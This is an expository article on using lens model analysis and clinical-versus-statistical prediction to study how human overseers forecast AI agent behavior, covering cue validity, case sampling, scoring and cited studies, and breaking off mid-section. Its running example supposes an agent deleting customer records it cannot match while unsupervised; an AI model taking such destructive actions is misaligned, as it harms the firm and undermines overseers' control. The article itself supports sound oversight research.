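# Lens model analysis of how human overseers predict AI behavior

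## The lens model, and the contest between judgment and formula

Lens model analysis is a method from psychology for studying how people judge things they cannot observe directly. Psychologists have applied it to physicians, weather forecasters and investors, among others. People who work with AI routinely have to predict how a system will behave, and the method suits that judgment too.

Suppose an engineer at a small insurance firm wants an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out a task over many steps with little help, to move ten years of customer records into a new database. The job will take most of the night. She can leave the agent alone until morning, or she can make it stop for approval before every change, which means somebody has to stay up. If the agent would have done the job properly anyway, the approvals waste a night. If it deletes records it can't match and nobody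 is watching, the firm spends a week restoring them. She has only indirect evidence of how the agent will behave. It handled two smaller migrations last month, its written plan looks sensible, it rates its own chance of success as high, the vendor publishes good test scores, and she would find the task tedious but easy herself.

The engineer is an overseer, a person who must predict an AI system's behavior in order to deploy, supervise, correct or audit it. Egon Brunswik, a psychologist who moved from Vienna to Berkeley in the 1930s, provided the tools for finding out which information a person relies on to make a prediction and whether that information is predictive. In 1954, Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, asked whether a simple formula would predict better than the person.

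### Brunswik's lens

Brunswik started from visual perception. Someone looking at a distant tree cannot see its height directly and must infer it from the size of the image, the haze, and the objects nearby. While many of his contemporaries studied perception through illusions, where such inferences fail, Brunswik wanted to know how people manage in their normal surroundings, where the signs are unreliable but usable. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, trace the image of a lens to Brunswik's colleague Fritz Heider, who sketched it in private notebooks and, unlike Brunswik, was not concerned with experiments or measurement.

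A woman leaving home at eight in the morning wants to know whether it will rain by the afternoon. She can't observe the afternoon's weather yet, but she can see dark cloud and feel the damp air, she remembers that it rained yesterday, and her knee aches. From these signs she concludes that it will probably rain, and she takes an umbrella.

The afternoon's weather is the criterion, the outcome she is predicting. The cloud, the damp, yesterday's rain and the knee are cues, pieces of information she has before the outcome. Each cue has a cue validity, which is how strongly it goes with the criterion across many days. Dark cloud goes with rain fairly strongly, though plenty of dark mornings stay dry, and the knee may have no validity at all. Each cue also has a cue weight, which is how strongly her predictions follow it across those same days. Nothing forces the weights to match the validities,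 and she may well trust the knee more than the cloud. Her achievement is the correlation between her predictions and the weather that actually arrives, that is, how closely the two rise and fall together. (The psychological literature often has "ecological validity" for cue validity and "cue utilization" for cue weight.)

A lens model diagram places the cues in a column in the middle, like the glass of a lens. Lines run from the cues to the criterion on the left and to the judgment on the right, so the left half describes the world and the right half describes the person. Kaufmann and colleagues insist on studying both halves because one forecaster may ignore a good cue while another relies on a worthless one, and their achievement can be equally low.

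Cues also overlap. Dark clouds and damp air tend to occur together, so a forecaster who ignores one of them may lose very little accuracy. People are also inconsistent, and often make different judgments when given identical cues on two occasions. Brunswik wrote that coming to terms with the environment "can thus never become foolproof", and he attributed this more to unreliable links between cues and objects than to defects in the perceiver.

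In 1955, Kenneth Hammond extended the lens model from perception to professional judgment. He had ten clinical psychologists each estimate the IQs of 78 patients from their records, using four factors from the Rorschach inkblot test as cues, and compared the estimates with the patients' scores on a standard IQ test. Because he had numbers for the cues, the judgments and the criterion, he could work out the lines of the diagram separately for each clinician. A study of overseers also needs many cases, with the same set of cues, a prediction and the outcome recorded for each.

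The engineer's problem fits the diagram without much forcing.

| Part of the lens | The umbrella | The engineer and the agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Criterion | Whether it rains by the afternoon | What the agent does with the records |
| Cues | Cloud, damp air, yesterday's rain, the knee | Earlier migrations, the written plan, the agent's stated confidence, vendor test scores, how hard she would find the task |
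| Judgment | "Probably rain" | "Probably safe to leave alone" |
| Cue validity | How strongly dark cloud goes with rain, over many days | How strongly stated confidence goes with a job done properly, over many tasks |
| Cue weight | How closely her forecasts follow the cloud | How closely the engineer's predictions follow the stated confidence |
| Achievement | How closely her forecasts track the weather | How closely the engineer's predictions track what the agent does |

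Only the top three rows apply to a single night. Validity, weight and achievement describe a series of cases, so nobody can tell from one successful migration whether the engineer predicted well or got lucky. A researcher estimates the weights from the engineer's predictions, not from what she believes about her own reasoning, so the result may surprise her.

Since Hammond's work, researchers have applied the framework in business, education, medicine and accounting. They have also applied it to people working with machines, for example in human-automated judge learning, a method in which a person and an automated judge work on the same cases.

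### Meehl's question

Parole boards, psychiatrists and admissions committees have to predict what people will do. They usually read a file, perhaps hold an interview, then think about the evidence and discuss it. The alternative of using a formula has existed since at least 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 parolees in Illinois. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, believe his was the earliest comparison of the two methods. Burgess took 21 facts about each prisoner, such as age, type of crime and number of previous offenses, and counted the ones that experts considered favorable, giving each the same weight. Three prison psychiatrists with access to all 21 facts made their own predictions about the same kind of outcome.

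Meehl's 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, generalized such comparisons by asking whether a person or a formula makes better predictions from a given set of facts about a case. To ask this clearly, he had to separate gathering information from combining it, a distinction that *Meehl's contribution to clinical versus statistical prediction* (Grove and Lloyd, 2006) calls "crucial".

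The debate is about what someone does with data after collecting it, though it is easy to mistake it for a debate between interviews and tests, or between soft and hard information. A psychologist can form an overall impression from a page of test scores, and a clerk can add up points for things an interviewer wrote down.

Clinical prediction means combining information by human judgment, in any field. The word "clinical" is left over from the debate's origins. An engineer who thinks over her evidence and decides to trust an agent has made a clinical prediction. Statistical prediction means combining information by a fixed rule or formula, such as a regression equation, a table of past frequencies, a cut-off on one number or a simple count like Burgess's. The rule need not be sophisticated, but the same inputs must always produce the same output. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical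 Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, state that the two terms refer to how data are combined, not where they came from.

A formula can use human ratings as inputs. In 1941 a researcher named Wittman built a 30-item scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Psychiatrists rated the items from the patient's history and an examination. Some items were close to plain fact, such as how long the psychosis had lasted. Others were highly interpretive, such as whether the patient had an "anal-erotic" or an "oral-erotic" character. The predictions still counted as statistical because Wittman had fixed the weights in advance and nobody adjusted the total for an individual patient.

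The same goes for the engineer. Suppose she reads the agent's plan and rates its soundness from one to five, which is a human judgment and possibly a skilled one. The prediction is statistical if the firm adds her rating to the number of earlier successes and leaves the agent alone whenever the total exceeds a fixed threshold. It is clinical if she looks at both numbers and makes up her mind.

Hillel Einhorn's 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease, which Dawes and colleagues describe, shows what the distinction can reveal. Pathologists rated patients' biopsy slides on nine features and also rated each slide's overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that used the nine feature ratings was modestly related to survival. The pathologists had evidently seen something useful in the slides but lost it when they combined the features into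 an overall rating. If Einhorn had collected only the overall ratings, he would probably have concluded that the slides held no useful information or that the pathologists couldn't see it.

A language model used as a judge to predict what another AI system will do fits neither definition comfortably. The judge is software, but nobody has written down the rule by which it combines the cues, and it may give a different answer on a second run. It seems safest to keep results on such AI judges separate from those on people and those on formulas.

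Grove and Meehl argue that people can use both judgment and formula in research, where each method can suggest improvements to the other, but must choose between them when they disagree about a decision. They were answering a common objection to Meehl, that sensible people use both methods and so there is no contest. Suppose an equation predicts that an applicant will do well in dental school, and the dean's committee, reading the same facts, predicts that the applicant will do poorly. The school can't both admit and reject the applicant. An overseer faces the same choice when her checklist favors leaving the agent alone and her own judgment favors intervening. The firm could let her overrule the checklist in some cases, but to do that sensibly it would have to know whether her judgment or the checklist predicts better in those cases, which is the question Meehl asked.

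### Where the error lies and what it costs

Brunswik's followers and Meehl's worked on overlapping problems, and a study of overseers needs both lines of work. Suppose the engineer has made poor predictions for a hundred tasks. Her cues may be weak, in which case no one could have done much better with them and she needs different information. Or the available cues may be good, but she has relied on the wrong ones. Or her policy may be sound, but she applies it inconsistently, trusting a plan on Monday that she would have doubted on Thursday. Researchers can separate these possibilities numerically with the lens model equation, which breaks achievement into parts due to the task and parts due to the judge.

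The diagram doesn't directly show whether a faulty weight matters. Suppose the engineer relies far too much on the agent's stated confidence and too little on its record with similar tasks. If agents with good records also tend to be confident, her mistake barely affects her predictions, just as a forecaster who has noticed the cloud can ignore the damp air. If confidence and record often differ, the mistake could make her predictions much worse. To find out, one can run a formula over the same hundred tasks with the same cues, and count the bad outcomes that it would have flagged and the engineer did not.

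The contest has the opposite weakness when run alone, because it shows whether judgment or the formula predicts better but not why. A firm that learns only that a checklist predicted better than its overseers doesn't know whether to train them, give them better information or take the decision away from them.

Dawes and colleagues use lens model analysis to explain why comparisons since 1954 have heavily favored formulas over human judgment. They divide a judge's predictions into a random part, a part that a weighted sum of the recorded cues can reproduce, and a stable remainder that presumably reflects intuition or a sense for patterns. In the research they review, only the weighted-sum part is related to the outcome, although one would expect expertise to show in the stable remainder.

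That research is about clinicians and similar judges, and it may not carry over to people overseeing AI. An engineer might know that one table in the old database is corrupt. If the recorded cues don't include that fact, as here, her remainder would contain real knowledge. Dawes and colleagues consider a similar possibility in a few medical studies that favored the doctors, who had examined the patients in person and may have noticed valid signs that the formula lacked. They answer that one could record those signs and add them to the formula, which is reasonable when the signs recur but helps less with a corrupt table that nobody will encounter again.

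### The Trustworthiness Assessment Model

*How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) explicitly applies Brunswik's lens to people assessing AI systems. Its Trustworthiness Assessment Model also draws on the psychologist David Funder, who in 1995 set out the conditions under which people judge one another's personalities correctly. An observer might conclude that a talkative person in colorful clothes is an extravert. On Funder's account, this conclusion is accurate only if the cues are relevant to extraversion and available to the observer, and the observer detects them and uses them properly.

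In the 2025 model, an AI system has an actual trustworthiness, which no one can observe directly. People judge it from cues, and Funder's four conditions determine how well this perceived trustworthiness matches the actual one. The engineer could go wrong at any of them. The vendor's headline test scores may have little to do with messy insurance records. The vendor may have run a more relevant test and never published it, or published it behind a link that she didn't notice. Or she may have read it and given it little thought because last month's two migrations were fresher in her mind. Schlicker and colleagues cite research suggesting that lay people tend to let a handful of personal experiences outweigh large-scale testing. They also point out that a humanlike manner can raise trust in a system, although this cue may carry no information because a developer can give that manner to any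 system, whatever its abilities.

In the lens model's terms, relevance is cue validity and utilization is roughly cue weight. Availability and detection help explain a cue weight near zero, which could mean that the overseer dismissed the cue or that she never saw it. Retraining might help an overseer who dismissed the cue, while one who never saw it needs a better screen layout. These distinctions also separate an accurate assessment from a justified one. An overseer may use every cue she has correctly and still be wrong because the cue that would have warned her was unavailable.

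Many cues come from other people. Designers, certification bodies, managers and colleagues each assess a system and pass on test reports, labels or recommendations, which Schlicker and colleagues call secondary cues. These cues reflect the standards of whoever produced them, so an engineer who relies on a certificate may not know whether the certifier cared about deleted records. Cues can also become outdated, and Schlicker and colleagues suggest that performance figures could carry an expiration date.

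This matters for the human oversight that the European Union's AI Act requires for high-risk uses, because people can oversee a system effectively only if they can tell when to rely on its output and when to reject it. But the Trustworthiness Assessment Model is purely conceptual, with no data or cue weights. Its creators leave open which cues matter most and how people combine them, though they suspect that the combination is nonlinear and that single cues and their order sometimes change the whole assessment. They also expect that people will often be unaware of which cues they used, which is a good reason to estimate the weights from people's predictions instead of asking for them.

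Filling in the model's weights requires replacing its criterion, actual trustworthiness, with one that can be checked. Actual trustworthiness is hidden, and it also depends on each person's standards, so two people could both assess the same agent correctly and still disagree. Whether the agent deleted records it was instructed to keep is a much narrower criterion, but the engineer can check it in the morning.

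## Choosing the behavior, the cases and the judges

### The behavior

A firm that wants to study its overseers must first decide what they should predict. Success or failure on the whole task is the easiest criterion to understand, and the firm probably records it already. Overseers could instead predict which option the agent will choose at a given point, such as whether it will delete, merge or skip a customer record it can't match, or stop and ask. They could also predict how often the agent does something over many attempts. If the vendor plans to train the agent further on insurance data, they could predict whether it will delete more or fewer records afterwards.

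Recording only success or failure groups very different outcomes together. An agent that stalls at midnight and one that deletes a database table have both failed, but the stall sets work back one night and the deletion sets it back a week. The cues that warn of a stall may also be useless for predicting a deletion. If the overseer's decision depends on one kind of damage, that damage is the better criterion, but it happens less often than failure in general, so the researcher needs more cases to observe it.

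Agents built on language models usually choose their words partly at random. The same agent with the same instructions may keep every record on one run and delete some on the next, so a single run is a poor measure of how it behaves on that task. Suppose the agent's chance of deleting something averages 30 percent across the firm's tasks, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If the researcher runs each task once and scores a deletion as 1 and anything else as 0, even an overseer who knows the exact chance for every task will have an achievement of only about 0.44.

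Repeated runs raise that ceiling. With n runs per task, the highest correlation anyone can expect is

√( σ² / ( σ² + (μ(1 − μ) − σ²) / n ) )

where μ is the average chance of a deletion and σ is the standard deviation between tasks. In the example, ten runs per task lift the ceiling to about 0.84 and fifty lift it to 0.96. The criterion is then a rate, the share of runs in which the agent deleted something. A researcher who skips this step may conclude that nobody can predict the agent, when the real trouble is that one run per task measures its behavior badly. A change after training needs even more runs, because it is the difference between two rates and carries the sampling error of both.

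Noisy outcomes may also make the judges worse. In the Brunswik Society's *Newsletter 2002*, Christopher Anderson and Thomas Stewart report a meta-analysis in which people judged less consistently when the outcome was harder to predict, which lowered their accuracy further than the ceiling alone would. Extra runs of the agent often add little work, since the overseer reads each case only once however many times the agent attempts it.

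### The cases

Brunswik thought that psychologists sampled people carefully but took little care in sampling situations. He proposed representative design, in which the researcher draws cases from the situations to which the conclusion will apply, so that the cues occur as often and overlap as much as they do in those situations. For the insurance firm, that could mean listing every job, however dull, that it considered giving to the agent last year and drawing a hundred at random.

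Cases drawn only from the incident file can mislead, because the file leaves out the jobs that succeeded. Suppose the agent failed on 50 of 1,000 jobs and had rated its chance of success as high on 40 of those 50. Someone who reads only the file might take high stated confidence as a warning sign. But if the agent was confident on 900 of the 1,000 jobs, it failed on about 4 percent of those and 10 percent of the rest, so high confidence went with success.

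Adding 50 successes to balance the set fixes that mistake but introduces another. Suppose an overseer raises the alarm on eight in ten failures and one in ten successes. In the balanced set she raises 45 alarms, and 40 are right. Over the full 1,000 jobs she raises 135, and the same 40 are right, so about seven in ten of her alarms are false. A firm that saw only the balanced result would greatly overestimate how often her alarms are right.

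Still, a purely random sample of a hundred jobs would contain about five failures, too few to learn much from. A researcher can draw extra failures if she knows what fraction of the failures and of the successes she sampled, and then weight the cases back to their real proportions. In the balanced set, each success would count 19 times as much as each failure. This works only if the failures are a random sample of all failures, including unreported ones. Weighting also can't undo any effect on the overseer, who may start to expect failure after seeing it in half the cases.

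Experiments can also use representative cases. Kirlik, in *Cognitive Engineering*, describes studies that test a new display or a kind of training on cases that resemble the real setting. The firm could use the same hundred jobs for all its overseers and show the agent's stated confidence to only half of the overseers.

### Scoring the predictions

Raw accuracy is misleading when the behavior is rare. An overseer who predicts success on all 1,000 jobs is right 95 percent of the time but never catches a failure. Even in AlignmentForecastBench, a benchmark for forecasts of AI behavior where the base rate is 22 percent, answering "no" every time would be right in 78 percent of cases.

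It is better to ask judges for probabilities. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the behavior occurred and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only how well the forecasts rank the cases. It equals the chance that a random case in which the behavior occurred had a higher forecast than a random case in which it didn't, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

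| Job | Forecast chance of deletion | Did the agent delete records? | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.1 | No | 0.01 |
| B | 0.2 | No | 0.04 |
| C | 0.3 | Yes | 0.49 |
| D | 0.4 | No | 0.16 |
| E | 0.8 | Yes | 0.04 |

The squared errors average 0.148, which is the Brier score. Someone who knew only that the agent deletes records on two jobs in five, and forecast 0.4 every time, would score 0.24, so these forecasts are better than using the base rate alone. For AUROC, there are six ways to pair a job with a deletion and a job without one. The job with the deletion has the higher forecast in every pair except C and D, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

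Suppose the engineer had halved every forecast. The order would be the same, so AUROC wouldn't change. Her achievement wouldn't change either, because a correlation doesn't depend on the forecasts' scale. But her Brier score would worsen to 0.227, and if the firm requires approval only when the forecast chance of deletion is above 50 percent, the agent would run job E unsupervised. The Brier score can also mislead. If a behavior has a 5 percent base rate, a constant forecast of 5 percent scores below 0.05, which looks excellent. A low Brier score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score from always forecasting the base rate.

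The choice of measure can change a study's conclusions. In *Comparing three methods of measuring human judgment performance*, Bass and Rudra (2002) scored one air traffic experiment with the lens model's measures and with two kinds of signal detection analysis. Different effects were significant under different measures, and Bass and Rudra warn against relying on any single one.

### When there are many possible actions

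Right-or-wrong scoring has another problem when the agent has dozens of options. In *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2025) had 86 people, none of whom studied computer science, watch an agent play a game like tic-tac-toe, with four in a row to win on a board of 36 squares. After watching three games, they predicted which square the agent would take next at four points in another game. Eight groups saw different combinations of three explanations of the agent's evaluations, or no explanation.

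Only ten people predicted the first move correctly, and only three each predicted the second and third. About nine in ten predicted the fourth, which was a winning move. Because nearly everyone was wrong on the first three moves and right on the fourth, the groups' results looked alike. But many of the wrong answers were close. On the second move, 62 percent of people picked the same wrong square, which the agent had ranked among its top four.

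The agent gave every square a value, which let Koujalgi and colleagues award partial credit. They measured how far the predicted square fell below the agent's actual choice, in both value and rank. The only significant difference was in rank on the first move, where the group that had seen two of the explanations together did worse than the others. Their predictions were on average 15 places below the agent's choice, compared with 5 to 11 places for the other groups. A reanalysis of an older experiment, in which 124 people chose among four actions, found no significant differences. Koujalgi and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether their techniques were good enough. Partial credit is a sensible idea, but there is little evidence for it so far, and it can't fix a set of cases in which every case is too easy or every case is too hard.

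Equal steps in rank can also be unequal steps in value. At one decision in the older experiment, the agent valued its four options at 31, −28, −284 and −313 points, so the drop from second to third was more than four times the drop from first to second.

Many agents don't produce a value for every option, but a researcher can run the agent repeatedly, count how often it takes each option, and give an overseer credit for naming its second most common choice. Whether she should get that credit depends on the purpose of the study. If the agent usually skips an unmatched record and sometimes deletes it, an overseer who predicts "skip" will usually be right, but the firm needs to know about the deletions.

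### Human-automated judge learning

The closest precedent for a lens model study of overseers is human-automated judge learning, a design from aviation research. A person learns to make a judgment, works alongside a machine that makes the same judgment, and finally tries to predict the machine's judgments. In the Brunswik Society newsletter, Ellen Bass traces the design to a method for studying interpersonal learning that Kenneth Hammond published with Wilkins and Todd in 1966. In that method, two people worked on the same cases. The researchers measured what each had learned about the task from the other and, separately, how well each could predict the other's judgments, because someone can do well on one of these and badly on the other.

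In *Human-Automated Judge Learning*, Bass and Pritchett (2008) replaced the second person with an automated judge. Yoon, He and Bolton describe the task in *A LAMSTAR Network-Based Human Judgment Analysis*. A participant watched a cockpit display with their own aircraft at the center and an intruding aircraft approaching at the same altitude. After 15 to 30 seconds, they judged the probability that the intruder would come within five nautical miles. The readings of speed, heading and position contained errors, so the geometry alone didn't determine the answer. The criterion was a probability calculated from the positions, paths and error distributions, so the researchers didn't have to score judgments against single noisy outcomes.

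Sixteen people took part in three phases of up to 180 trials each. In the training phase, they judged alone. In the interactive phase, they gave a judgment, saw the automation's judgment of the same case, and could then revise their own. In the prediction phase, they gave their own judgment and also predicted the automation's.

Each phase supplies different measures. Achievement is measured for both the person and the automation. Conflict is how far the two disagree before the person has seen the automation's answer, and compromise is how far the person then moves toward it. Adaptation is the slower change in which the person's first judgments come to resemble the automation's. Understanding, measured in the last phase, is how closely the person's predictions match the automation's actual output. Bass and Pritchett (2009), in *Human–Automated Judgment Learning*, also separate actual similarity,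 how close the person's judgments are to the automation's, from assumed similarity, how close the person believes they are. An overseer with high assumed similarity and low actual similarity wrongly thinks the system reasons as she does.

The experiment crossed the level of sensor noise during training with whether the display gave information about the automation's strategy. The display affected both conflict and compromise. Participants also learned from the automation over time, and those with higher achievement on the task were better at predicting it. Bass and Pritchett (2002), in *Human-Automated Judgment Learning*, had reported this last result only as a trend, along with a tendency for the better judges to overestimate how close they were to the automation.

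The result doesn't show that the people who are best at a task should oversee the AI system that does it. The automation was judging the same probability as the participants, so if it judged well, anyone who came close to the truth also came close to the automation, whether or not they understood how it worked. An overseer mostly needs to predict where a system will go wrong, and in those cases her own correct answer is a poor guide to the system's answer. To test whether good judges understand the system, a study would need many cases in which it errs, and would have to check whether they predict those errors too.

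The cases also fell short of representative design in one respect. The researchers placed the intruding aircraft so that all conflict probabilities were about equally common, whereas in real traffic most aircraft pass at a safe distance. An even spread makes the weights easier to estimate, but it is little help in estimating how many false alarms a pilot would raise on an ordinary flight.

Yoon and colleagues later reanalyzed the first 45 trials of six participants, all engineering students, and found that achievement was low. The two with the lowest achievement gave higher probabilities of a conflict when the expected miss distance was larger, which is backwards. Averaging over the six would have hidden this error.

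### The judges and the number of cases

Representative design applies to people as well as cases, so the judges should be those who will make the decision in practice, or very similar people. Users know how the system has behaved in their own work. Domain experts, such as a records manager at the insurance firm, know which jobs are hard and which mistakes are serious. AI researchers know how such systems are trained and how they tend to fail, but may know nothing about insurance records. Students are easy to recruit, but their results may not carry over to other groups. Yoon and colleagues suspect that their novices judged less linearly than experts would have. If the firm hasn't yet decided who should oversee the agent, it can test more than one group, since expertise and feedback may both affect how well people predict.

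All judges should see the same cases if possible. Yoon and colleagues could use only six of the sixteen participants, partly because the others had seen different trials at that point in the experiment.

The lens model describes one judge at a time, so the number of cases per judge matters more than the total. The four predictions per person in the board-game study are far too few. With 45 cases, the number in one air traffic session, an observed achievement of 0.40 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.12 to 0.62, so the overseer could be nearly useless or good. With 180 cases, the interval narrows to about 0.27 to 0.52.

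The number of cues also matters, because a regression with many cues can make a judge who is guessing seem to have a fairly consistent policy. Bass and Pritchett used two cues, the expected miss distance and the amount of noise, and fitted their regressions for the prediction phase to 45 trials. If a researcher fits five cues to 45 random predictions, the model will still correlate with those predictions at about 0.34. With twenty cues, the correlation is about 0.67.

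A hundred cases and a handful of cues is a reasonable but demanding target for one overseer. An air traffic trial took half a minute at most, but reading an agent's plan and its record on earlier jobs might take three minutes. A hundred such cases would take five hours, which she would probably have to spread over several days.

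## Measuring what the AI system's behavior depends on

After choosing the cases and recording what the agent did in each, a researcher can analyze the left half of the lens, which links the cues to the outcome. This analysis requires a value for every cue in every case, but no human judges.

### Listing and coding the cues

At the insurance firm, the candidate cues are whatever someone could know at six in the evening, before the agent starts. Besides the engineer's original cues, they include the number of records and tables in the job, the length of the instructions, and whether the agent's plan includes a backup. The list should also include cues that overseers mention but the researcher thinks are worthless, because she can't show that people rely on a cue she left out.

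Each cue then needs a coding rule that two people would apply the same way. A yes-or-no question such as "Does the plan make a backup before the first deletion?" is usable, but "The plan looks sound" is too vague. Two coders can try the rules on twenty jobs, and the researcher can rewrite any rule they often disagree on. The coders shouldn't know how the jobs turned out, because anyone who knows that the agent wiped a table will probably judge its plan to be vaguer than they otherwise would.

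*What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (Al-Haque and Johnson, 2026) computed 63 features of 45,769 tasks in which an agent had to resolve a reported software issue. Eighteen features described the correct fix, such as the number of separate places it changed. Another 14 described the code repository, and 31 described the written request. The agent had attempted each task 4.8 times on average. The features predicted which tasks it could solve (AUROC 0.863), and the most important were how scattered the fix was and how large the repository was.

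However, an overseer can't use the features of the correct fix as cues, because nobody has the fix when the agent starts work. They are useful to people who build benchmarks, who already have the answers. An engineer with a new fault report would have to guess how scattered the fix will be, and her guess would be a different and probably weaker cue.

### Reading validities from a regression

A cue's validity is its correlation with the criterion. A regression finds the weighted sum of all the cues that best reproduces the criterion. For a yes-or-no outcome, logistic regression uses a weighted sum to estimate the probability of a yes. The correlation between the weighted sum and the criterion is the predictability, R_e.

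When cues overlap, the coefficients in the sum can differ a lot from the validities. Suppose the number of records correlates 0.5 with the agent's deletion rate, the number of tables correlates 0.4 with it, and the two cues correlate 0.8 with each other. If all three variables are standardized, the coefficient for records is

β₁ = (r₁ − r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²) = (0.5 − 0.4 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.64) = 0.5

and the same formula with the cues exchanged gives exactly 0 for tables. The number of tables is still a valid cue, and an overseer who knew nothing else should use it. It just adds nothing for someone who already knows the number of records.

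Overlap also makes the coefficients unstable. If the validity of tables had been 0.35, the coefficient for tables would have been −0.14, and a reader might have concluded that extra tables protect the data. With a hundred jobs, that coefficient has a standard error of about 0.15, so chance alone could produce either sign.

The variance inflation factor measures this problem. It equals 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of a cue's variance that the other cues explain. The standard error of the cue's coefficient grows with the square root of this factor. Al-Haque and Johnson dropped features one at a time until no factor exceeded 10. This removed nine of the 63, including the total number of changed lines, which equals the lines added plus the lines deleted. A limit of 10 is fairly generous, since it allows standard errors about three times as large as they would be without overlap. Another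 remedy is ridge regression, which shrinks all the coefficients toward zero and makes them steadier. With either remedy, reporting the validities next to the coefficients helps.

A regression also fits chance patterns in the cases used to fit it, so the researcher should measure predictability on cases left out of the fit. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) used 34 text properties to predict whether a person or an AI had written each of 300 short chat messages. Predictability was 0.56 on the messages used for fitting but 0.40 on messages left out.

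The held-out cases must also be unrelated to the training cases. Laubrock held out whole groups of texts that came from the same original. Al-Haque and Johnson split their data by task, but the tasks came from only 1,553 repositories, so most test tasks probably shared a repository with tasks in the training data. A flexible model could use the exact number of files to identify a repository and then predict the agent's usual success rate there. The 0.863 may therefore be too high for an unfamiliar repository.

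### Validity without dependence

Imagine that the firm finds more failures among jobs with long prompts, and a manager proposes to cut every prompt to one page. These are the firm's last 400 jobs:

| | Short prompt | Long prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple jobs | 8 of 160 failed (5%) | 2 of 40 failed (5%) |
| Complex jobs | 12 of 40 failed (30%) | 48 of 160 failed (30%) |
| All jobs | 20 of 200 failed (10%) | 50 of 200 failed (25%) |

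Jobs with long prompts fail two and a half times as often as jobs with short ones, so prompt length is a valid cue. But complex jobs tend to need longer instructions, and among jobs of the same complexity, prompt length doesn't affect the failure rate. A complex job with a shortened prompt will still fail 30 percent of the time, or more often if the manager cuts something the agent needed.

The agent's behavior causally depends on a cue if changing that cue alone changes the behavior. An overseer deciding which jobs to watch tonight needs only a valid cue, so prompt length is a decent substitute for job complexity if nobody has recorded the complexity. The manager needs a cue that the behavior depends on, because he wants to change the outcome by changing the cue.

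Dependence also matters to an overseer when conditions change. If the firm adopts a template that makes every prompt long but the mix of jobs stays the same, an overseer who goes by length will expect a quarter of all jobs to fail, when only 17.5 percent will. A cue's validity can also reverse in a new setting. Laubrock found that properties that marked AI-written text among newspaper articles tended to mark human-written text among chat messages.

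In practice, prompt length and difficulty are hard to separate. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) gave sixteen language models batches of items to process and add up, such as movie reviews in which they had to count the positive ones. They kept only items that every model could handle when given one at a time. As the batches grew from 2 to 2,000 items, success rates fell below 20 percent. Larger batches also make longer prompts, so failures rose with prompt length. But the number of items had a stronger effect than length, even when they increased the length substantially.

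However, *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that five models' performance on math, coding and question answering fell by 13.9 to 85 percent as the input grew, even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information. So the firm has to test its own agent before concluding that its manager is wrong.

### Testing one cue at a time

An easy first step is to compare different runs of the same task. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) did this for ten models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Shorter reasoning went with higher accuracy within the same question, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the link. But a run may get longer because the model has already gone wrong and is stuck. To rule that out, a researcher has to intervene on the cue, for instance by removing reasoning steps.

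For prompt length, the firm could proceed as follows.

1. Draw a sample of jobs, hard ones included, and write two versions of each prompt that differ only in the cue. The longer version could add two pages of company background that has no bearing on the job.
2. Run the agent many times on each version, with the same settings and a fresh copy of the database every time.
3. For each job, subtract one deletion rate from the other, then average the differences over all jobs.
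4. Compare the average with the difference that ordinary sampling variation would produce between two batches of runs on identical prompts.

The last step matters because agents vary so much from run to run. With n runs per version, the standard error of the difference for one job is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

where p₁ and p₂ are the two deletion rates. If the agent deletes something in 15 of 50 runs with the short prompt and in 20 of 50 with the long one, the difference is 10 percentage points and its standard error is 9.5, so the result could easily be chance. If thirty jobs show the same average difference, the standard error falls to about 1.7 points and chance is no longer a plausible explanation. That figure assumes that length has the same effect on every job. The researcher should check it against the actual spread of the thirty differences.

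The effect often does vary. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) describes a test with 50 runs on each of 30 math problems, with and without a long input. The long input reduced accuracy mainly on the medium and hard problems. A firm that tested only its easy jobs might conclude that input length doesn't matter.

Changing only one thing is also surprisingly difficult. Some of the evidence in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* comes from masking, which leaves the extra text in the prompt but prevents the model from attending to it. Masking changes more than length, because it creates long positional gaps that models never encounter in training. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) reports a retrieval test in which masked filler lowered accuracy by 46 percentage points, while the same filler did not lower accuracy when left visible.

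The type of padding also affects accuracy. In the same work, a small model scored 59.1 percent on a multiple-choice exam without padding. With about 4,000 tokens of padding (a token is a word or part of one), it scored 57.5 percent if the padding was neutral text and 36.0 percent if it was blank space. The firm should therefore pad its test prompts with the kind of text its real prompts contain.

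### Language models as judges

The behavior an overseer must predict is often itself a judgment, such as a model's decision about which insurance claims to flag. In such cases, a researcher can estimate the model's cue weights by regressing its decisions on the cues, as she would for a human judge. In a lens model of the overseer, these weights describe the outcome side, because they show which cues predict the model's decisions. Three studies from 2026 estimate such weights, but none involved people predicting the models' decisions, so they are evidence only about AI judges.

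Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, compared models with organizations. They took 1,000 decisions of the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial, half of which had found a violation, and had GPT-5.4-mini code each case on 45 yes-or-no cues. Ten models then decided the same cases from structured profiles. Weller and Barkett fitted one ridge logistic regression to the court's decisions and one to each model's, and compared the coefficients by their cosine similarity:

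cos θ = (β_court · β_model) / (‖β_court‖ ‖β_model‖)

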